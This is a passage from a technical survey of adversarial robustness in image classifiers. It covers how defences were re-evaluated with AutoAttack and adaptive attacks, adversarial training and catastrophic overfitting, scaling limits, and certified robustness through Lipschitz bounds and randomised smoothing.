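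These errors changed the ranking of defences. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, including Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model. Sixteen of the others had a higher reported robust accuracy than that model's 47.04%, but seven of those sixteen were less robust than it under AutoAttack. One of the seven had the highest reported robust accuracy of all 25 models, 68.7%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 36.45%.

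AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so these results show that many published attacks were too weak, but not that a tester needs a custom attack. Tramèr and colleagues give better evidence that custom attacks are needed. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got round all of them, even though nearly all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack. Researchers behind twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results.

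The new attacks needed no new techniques and were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Some of the original tests had used a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal, so even an attack that fully maximised it could have missed an adversarial example. Others had reused an attack designed for an older defence.

One of the thirteen, by Hu and colleagues, shows what fitting an attack involves. It tries to detect adversarial examples with two checks:

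- The model's output should hardly change when the defence adds random noise to the image.
- An attack on the image should quickly reach a different class, because ordinary images tend to lie fairly close to a decision boundary.

An adversarial example just across the boundary fails the first check, and one far beyond it fails the second. Hu and colleagues had tested their defence with a loss made of four terms, which is hard to optimise because the terms compete. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran 100 steps of PGD to get an image x′ that the model misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the line back to the original image x:

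x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

If x_α was too far from the boundary, they moved it towards x, and if noise changed the output too much, they moved it back towards x′. This binary search usually found an image that passed both checks. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the images. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to a defence like this because it looks only for wrong answers and ignores the detector.

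### Fixed tests and leaderboards

Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but isn't robust. As a crude example, if an attack always produces the same perturbed image from a given test image, the defender can compute that image in advance and store the right answer for it. The attack then fails, although other adversarial examples remain nearby.

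If many groups try many designs and publish those with the best AutoAttack scores, some of the published defences will score well because of weaknesses in AutoAttack, even if nobody intended this. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recommend using existing attacks as a basic check and designing the main test for the specific defence. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely.

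The result of a custom attack depends on the skill and effort of the tester, who is often also the defence's designer and gains nothing by breaking it. Results from papers that use different custom attacks are also hard to compare.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard, deals with this by running AutoAttack on every entry and restricting which models may enter.

| Requirement | Example of a defence that fails it |
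|---|---|
| The input gradient is generally not zero | Rounding pixels before classifying the image |
| The same image always gives the same output | Resizing the image by a random amount |
| The model runs no optimisation loop while classifying | Searching for the closest image that a generative model can produce |

The leaderboard's rules exclude the main kinds of defence that Athalye and colleagues found to hide gradients, since AutoAttack's standard version would probably overstate their robustness. An excluded defence may still be robust, but this test can't measure it. The leaderboard also allows custom attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it shows the best known accuracy for each defence next to AutoAttack's figure.

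### Re-examined defences in 2025 and 2026

Talluri summarises several recent cases of this pattern. One concerns diffusion purification, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classification. Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests had computed the gradients through this process incorrectly and had sampled too little of its randomness. After they corrected both problems, the defence failed, even when it took a majority vote over several purified copies. Li and colleagues found in the same year that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

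Other attacks have also lowered the robust accuracy figures obtained with AutoAttack. Talluri cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and the combinations of minimum-norm attacks described earlier did better than AutoAttack under the 2-norm.

Some new papers still use older tests. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (June 2026), Khan, Gehring and Paaßen proposed a defence that limits how far a small input change can move an image's internal representation. They report in their background section how far AutoAttack had lowered earlier results, but they tested their own models with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their best MNIST model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an ∞-norm of 0.2. They say this robustness is empirical and not proven, so the true figure could be well below 52.9%.

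Custom attacks take expert time, which automation may eventually reduce. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool would be able to test defences comprehensively. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which Carlini and colleagues had language-model agents attack published defences. The agents broke up to 75% of simplified exercises but at most 21% of the defences in their original research code. Newer models may do better.

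### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and Norton, object that all this effort addresses a threat that hardly exists. They point to abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and say that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients.

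Network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, shows why an attacker's access to the model matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that an outsider has neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. The measurements that describe traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely, the way they could change pixels in an image. The practical attacks change the traffic without any knowledge of the model. If so, resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks would bring little benefit.

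This objection is strong as a claim about current priorities. An attacker who can get past a filter with a misspelled word has no reason to run PGD. But few organisations could detect such an attack, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it may seem. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Attackers may also turn to more elaborate methods once the simple ones stop working.

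*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that a weakness found with gradients may also be open to attackers who never compute one. Its attack uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidates and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could pick the candidates at random and do the rest the same way, though this would take more attempts. The argument is based on an assumption about such attackers, not a measurement of how often they would succeed.

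Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is one part of a larger system. The other parts sometimes protect the model, as with the printed ballots, where the printer and scanner stopped some attacks but barely affected others.

### Worst-case security and the risk of attack

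Apruzzese and colleagues' objection is about how often gradient attacks happen, while the argument for white-box testing is about what an attacker could achieve, so both can be right. A developer who claims that a model is secure against every perturbation within a budget needs the white-box test, even if nobody has ever attacked the model. But robust accuracy doesn't measure how likely an attack is, which a company needs to know when deciding which security measures to pay for.

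Attacks can do far less harm to a less robust system if it is attacked less often. Suppose two systems each process a million images. The first has a robust accuracy of 0% but receives only one adversarial image, which causes one mistake. The second has a robust accuracy of 60% but receives 1,000 adversarial images, which cause about 400 mistakes.

Kamal and colleagues' election model makes the missing information explicit. Let p_B be candidate B's share of the ballots and Δ be B's lead over candidate A, as a share of all ballots. Voters who choose neither leave the race blank. The attacker adds noise to A's bubble on a fraction c of the ballots. If the classifier reads every altered bubble as a vote, and officials discard any ballot that then has two votes, B's expected lead becomes

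Δ − c(1 + Δ − p_B)

If B would have won by 50% to 48%, altering c = 0.02 / 0.52, or 3.8%, of the ballots erases B's lead. With 100,000 ballots, the full formula gives A a 95% chance of winning when about 4.8% of them, or 4,800, are altered.

A white-box test run on printed images can estimate how often the classifier would misread an altered bubble, but not how easily someone could break into the printing company or whether a hand count of the paper ballots would reveal the fraud.

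## Training against the attack, and proving that none exists

In adversarial training, the defender uses the same attacks as a tester to build adversarial examples against the network's current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those examples, and repeats this until training ends. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the most reliable defences. It makes a network harder to attack but doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, so other researchers look for such proofs.

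### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues gave the trainer this objective:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here θ is the weights, and the average runs over images x with true class y. The inner maximum is the attacker's fixed-budget problem. Once the worst-case loss on an image is below log 2, no permitted perturbation can change the answer. The training loop alternates between the two halves of the objective:

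1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with a few steps of PGD from a new random start, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, keeping the perturbations fixed.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 8 levels. They saw no need for restarts because each image gets a new random start every epoch. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the now common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

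### Danskin's theorem

In step 3 the trainer treats the perturbation as fixed, although a real attacker would respond to new weights with a new perturbation. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, explains why the trainer can ignore that response. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss and φ(θ) for its maximum over all permitted δ. If the gradient of g with respect to θ is continuous and only one perturbation δ* reaches the maximum, then

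∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), with δ* held fixed

Suppose a model has one weight θ and one pixel, which the attacker perturbs by δ, and the loss is θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. If θ rises to 0.51, the worst perturbation becomes 0.51 and the loss rises to 0.13005. If δ had stayed at 0.5, the loss would be 0.13. The attacker's response adds only 0.00005 because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum.

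The theorem is weaker when several perturbations are equally bad. Suppose changing two weights by θ₁ and θ₂ changes the loss by θ₁ + 2θ₂ under one such perturbation and by θ₁ − 2θ₂ under another. A trainer who finds only the first perturbation moves the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). The loss under that perturbation falls by 0.5, but the loss under the other rises by 0.3, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the first weight would have reduced both losses. Mądry and colleagues state that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof establishes this only when the maximiser is unique.

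Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties are probably common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with similar losses when they restarted PGD. Real networks also have kinks where the gradient jumps, and PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to the part of the ball in which a local maximum is the highest point. A training step then lowers the maximum loss in that region, but isn't guaranteed to do so in the rest of the ball. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

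### When the attack is too weak

If the attack used in training misses the worst perturbations, training lowers the loss on the wrong ones. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on three kinds of CIFAR-10 image and attacked each version with perturbations of up to 8 pixel intensity levels.

| Training images | Normal accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
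| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified them better than normal ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and it produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to infer the label from them. Researchers call this label leaking. When the perturbation budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so one-step training can work.

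Training against a strong attack requires a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy on normal images from stability under attack. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + β × max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

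where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The attacker in this version tries to change the model's output, whatever the true label. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the normal image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total loss is 1.24, most of it from the change in output. A larger β favours stability over normal accuracy.

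### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training takes so much less computation that researchers have kept trying to make it work. Wong and colleagues found in 2020 that starting FGSM from a random point helps. Networks trained on one-step examples can resist PGD for many epochs (passes through the training data), but they can suddenly lose that resistance, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

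Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. The model's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, though it still resisted FGSM. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
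| Accuracy on normal images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity of the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A trainer who watched only normal accuracy and resistance to FGSM would think that training was going well. Adding a weak PGD attack would not have revealed the problem. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed, so the network had learned to mask its gradient.

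In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that collects work published with colleagues in 2023 and 2024, Lin (2025) offers an explanation of how the collapse starts. Some one-step examples fail to mislead the network they were built against, and Lin calls them abnormal adversarial examples. The earlier two-pixel case, in which the FGSM step lowered the loss by 0.03, shows how such a failure can arise. Training on abnormal examples bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. In one run with a budget of 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth epoch. A penalty that suppressed abnormal examples prevented it, which is good evidence that they help cause the collapse.

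Lin also found that the collapsing network forms what the thesis calls pseudo-robust shortcuts, which let it classify one-step examples correctly without becoming robust. Disturbing the weights by a different amount in each layer during training broke up these shortcuts. The thesis relates catastrophic overfitting to ordinary overfitting because in both the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes something similar, comparing the learned response to FGSM patterns with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network give a fixed answer. It attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores.

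Pan's measurements help explain why training doesn't repair the damage. Pan kept a running average of the weights, updated after each batch as 0.9995 times the old average plus 0.0005 times the current weights. This averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. The one-step loss hardly changes in that direction, so its gradient barely pushes the weights back toward the average.

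Pan resets the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops too far. With a training method designed for this purpose, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it. The networks trained with the reset reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The reset failed with plain FGSM training because the average eventually drifts there too. The method also needs a multi-step attack to detect the drop in accuracy, so it reduces the use of PGD without eliminating it.

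Other fixes add more noise before the step, adapt the step size, or reuse perturbations from earlier epochs. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, change the loss instead. Cross-entropy curves only so much as the logits change, which gives them the bound

L(f(x + δ)) ≤ L(f(x)) + Δ·∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖Δ‖₂²

where f now denotes the logits and Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x). Training on the right-hand side makes the logits change less under attack, and improved robustness in their tests. The inequality covers only the perturbation that the attack found, so a one-step attack can still miss a worse one.

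### The best robust accuracy so far

This line of work started from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Larger networks and tens of millions of synthetic training images from generative models helped raise the best figure under AutoAttack to 71.07% by 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, using 300 million synthetic images and a 94-layer network.

That was still the highest verified figure on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists the model first. A modified version, MeanSparse, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. It adds an operation to the trained network that removes small variations of its features around their average. When testers replaced this operation with a smooth substitute on the backward pass, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network,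 which showed that the apparent gain came from making the gradient harder to use.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted attack. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, so it places MeanSparse below a 2023 model with 42.66%.

### The scaling law and its limit

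Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how much further larger networks and datasets could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. If the synthetic images were statistically indistinguishable from real ones, the formula would be

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but nothing reduces E. Poorer images raise both B and E. The formula also gives the best way to spend extra computation. With 100 times as much, the network should have about 9 times as many weights and see about 11 times as many images.

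This advice worked in practice. A leading 2023 model with 267 million weights reached 70.69%. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%.

The fitted constants put E at about 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. This is close to the estimate for people, whose errors at this budget come partly from images that no longer show their original class. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, nearly a billion times what the best model from Bartoldson and colleagues needed. They estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

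The 10³⁰ figure extends a curve about nine powers of ten beyond the data, so a small error in α or β would change it enormously. The plateau is also uncertain because it depends on a perfect image generator, which nobody has. Both estimates assume that the training method and type of network stay the same. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress will depend more on better algorithms and designs than on scale.

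Scale also seems to help under quite different threat models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 image models against black-box changes with no norm limit, such as overlaid shapes and altered styles. The attacks' average success rate was 3.2 points lower with a tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower with a tenfold increase in model size. Most of these models had no adversarial training, so the rates are weak evidence about white-box gradient attacks.

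### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A robust network cannot rely on patterns that predict well but break easily. In the earlier example with measurements A and B, a classifier that uses both is right about 99% of the time. If it has to ignore the fragile measurement B, its accuracy drops to 84%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The table gives the average difference in accuracy on normal images, in percentage points.

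| Dataset and budget | Against the best ordinary model | Against an ordinary model of similar design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ∞-norm of 8/255 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm of 0.5 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ∞-norm of 8/255 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ∞-norm of 4/255 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The second comparison is the better estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost by training for robustness, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs. But about half of its matches use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 gap under the ∞-norm hardly changes. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide network drops by a similar amount, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training.

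The averages include many old and weak models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ∞-norm trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points, about half the average gap for all 98 models. The ten most robust models still trail by 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The extra synthetic data that helped the robust CIFAR-10 models may explain part of their smaller gap, since ordinary models of similar design were usually trained without it.

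### What training under one norm does for the others

If a CIFAR-10 network resisted every perturbation within a customary budget for one p-norm, the inequalities between norms would give the largest perturbation size it was certain to resist under each of the other norms.

| Resists everything within | ∞-norm | 2-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm of 0.031 (8/255) | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
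| 2-norm of 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1-norm of 12 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |

Perfect resistance under the ∞-norm therefore guarantees resistance to 2-norm perturbations only up to a sixteenth of the usual budget, and to 1-norm perturbations only up to less than a three-hundredth of theirs. A real network may do much better than these minimums, but training under one norm doesn't optimize for that.

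Training can even favour the wrong solution. Suppose two linear classifiers can each use up to 100 pixels. Classifier A uses one pixel with a weight of 1 and has a margin of 0.5. Classifier B uses all 100 pixels with a weight of 0.01 each and has a margin of 0.4. The distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

| Classifier | ∞-norm | 2-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
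| A, one pixel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, 100 pixels | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |

Training against large ∞-norm perturbations would favour A, which is slightly better under that norm but eight times easier to fool under the 2-norm and 80 times easier under the 1-norm.

Mądry and colleagues found such specialisation in their MNIST network. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those had learned a threshold below which a pixel produces no output. If the threshold is 0.35, an attacker who can raise a black pixel by only 0.3 has no effect. An attacker with a 2-norm budget of 4.5 could turn 20 black pixels fully white, which would pass the threshold. Mądry and colleagues still measured quite good accuracy at that budget, but their figure may be too high because they used PGD, and the gradient through a filter is zero while its pixel is below the threshold.

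For CIFAR-10, Talluri reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten models from the ∞-norm leaderboard, presumably the accuracy they lose when the attacker may choose among several norms. Some of the ten are about ten points less robust than the current leader, so the gap for the best models may be different. Rankings also changed with the norm in tests by Scionis and colleagues, which likewise suggests that robustness depends on the norm.

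Training against changes not bounded by a p-norm has the same limits. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks then withstood patterns with new shapes but not patterns with new colours. A trainer can include several attacks and use whichever does the most damage to each image, but each added attack adds computation to training and covers only the changes it searches.

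### Proofs from a Lipschitz bound

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the model's answer on a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, and the accuracy measured under an attack, which is an upper bound.

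One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the model's output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between their inputs. If an image has logit margin m and the margin function is L-Lipschitz, no perturbation with norm below m/L can bring the margin to zero. For the four-pixel classifier, m is 0.5 and L under the ∞-norm is 8, so the certified radius is 0.0625. This radius is exactly the image's distance to the decision boundary, because a linear classifier's margin changes at the same rate everywhere.

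For deep networks the bound is usually much looser. Khan and colleagues note that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so no known method is fast in every case. A simple alternative is to multiply the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, and a margin of 2 then certifies a radius of only 0.002. This product overestimates L if no perturbation is stretched as much as possible in every layer. Training can keep each layer's constant small, but this restricts what the network can learn. In the extreme case, a network with L = 0 gives the same output for every image.

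Khan and colleagues apply the idea to networks that first turn an image into an internal representation and then classify that representation. If the classifier's output is the same everywhere within a distance ε of the representation, and the map from image to representation is L-Lipschitz around the image, then the whole model is robust within a distance ε/L of the image. With ε = 1.5 and L = 3, this radius is 0.5.

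Their own models have no such certificate. During training, they added random noise to images and penalised the network whenever its representation moved too far. Random noise rarely points in the worst direction, so a network can stay within the limit on every sample and still exceed it elsewhere. They therefore describe the models' robustness as empirical.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant of the original network. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the network answers A on a share p_A of all possible noisy copies and no other class exceeds p_B. The smoothed classifier then answers A for every perturbation with a 2-norm below

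R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The 90% of copies labelled A lose the most from this shift if the 10% with other labels are those lying farthest in the direction of δ. The boundary between the labels is then a flat surface at right angles to δ, and the probability of A after the shift is

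Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

For a perturbation of 0.3, class A keeps a probability of at least 0.75. At 0.64, its probability may fall to 0.5, equal to the other class's. No other arrangement of labels can lower A's probability further, so the certificate holds however complicated the network is.

Nobody can run every noisy copy, so the certificate relies on a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies give A, then p_A is at least about 0.87 with 99.9% confidence. With p_B set to the remaining 0.13, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if 100,000 copies all gave A, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 would be only about 1.9.

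The radius is also small in the ∞-norm. A 2-norm radius of 0.64 covers every CIFAR-10 perturbation of up to 3 levels per value, but covering the usual 8 levels would need a radius of 1.74. More noise makes a larger radius possible, but noise with σ = 0.5 is already typically half the pixel range and hides much of the picture. The network therefore has to learn from noisy images and may become less accurate. Classifying thousands of noisy copies is also slow. Khan and colleagues cite a classifier that compares images with stored examples and can certify an entire test set in about the time smoothing takes for one CIFAR-10 image.

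### Certified and attacked accuracy

Suppose a model is proven robust on 420 of 1,000 test images, and an attack fools it on 350, including any that it misclassifies without an attack. Its robust accuracy is then between 42% and 65%. For each of the remaining 230 images, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it. The gap between the two bounds was under one percentage point for the MNIST model mentioned earlier, but it can be much wider for a deep network with a loose certificate.

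Certified accuracy can also show that one model is more robust than another. Khan and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier by Voráček and Hein with a certified accuracy of 40.5% within a limit on LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 9.8% accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so a stronger attack could not reverse the order. This result is for a perceptual limit and does not carry over to p-norms.

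Attacks remain necessary because most of the strongest networks have no useful certificate. Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% is accuracy measured under attack, and without a proof the guaranteed lower bound is zero. A certificate also covers only one norm and one radius, and only an attack can show whether the model fails just beyond that radius or much farther away. Even within the radius, a certificate proves only that the model's prediction stays the same, so the original label may no longer be correct for the perturbed input.

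Attacks can also expose faulty certificates. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the code that computes the radius may contain a bug. If an attack changes the model's answer within the certified radius, the proof or its implementation is wrong. With randomised smoothing, the failure may instead be one of the rare cases that the stated confidence level allows.
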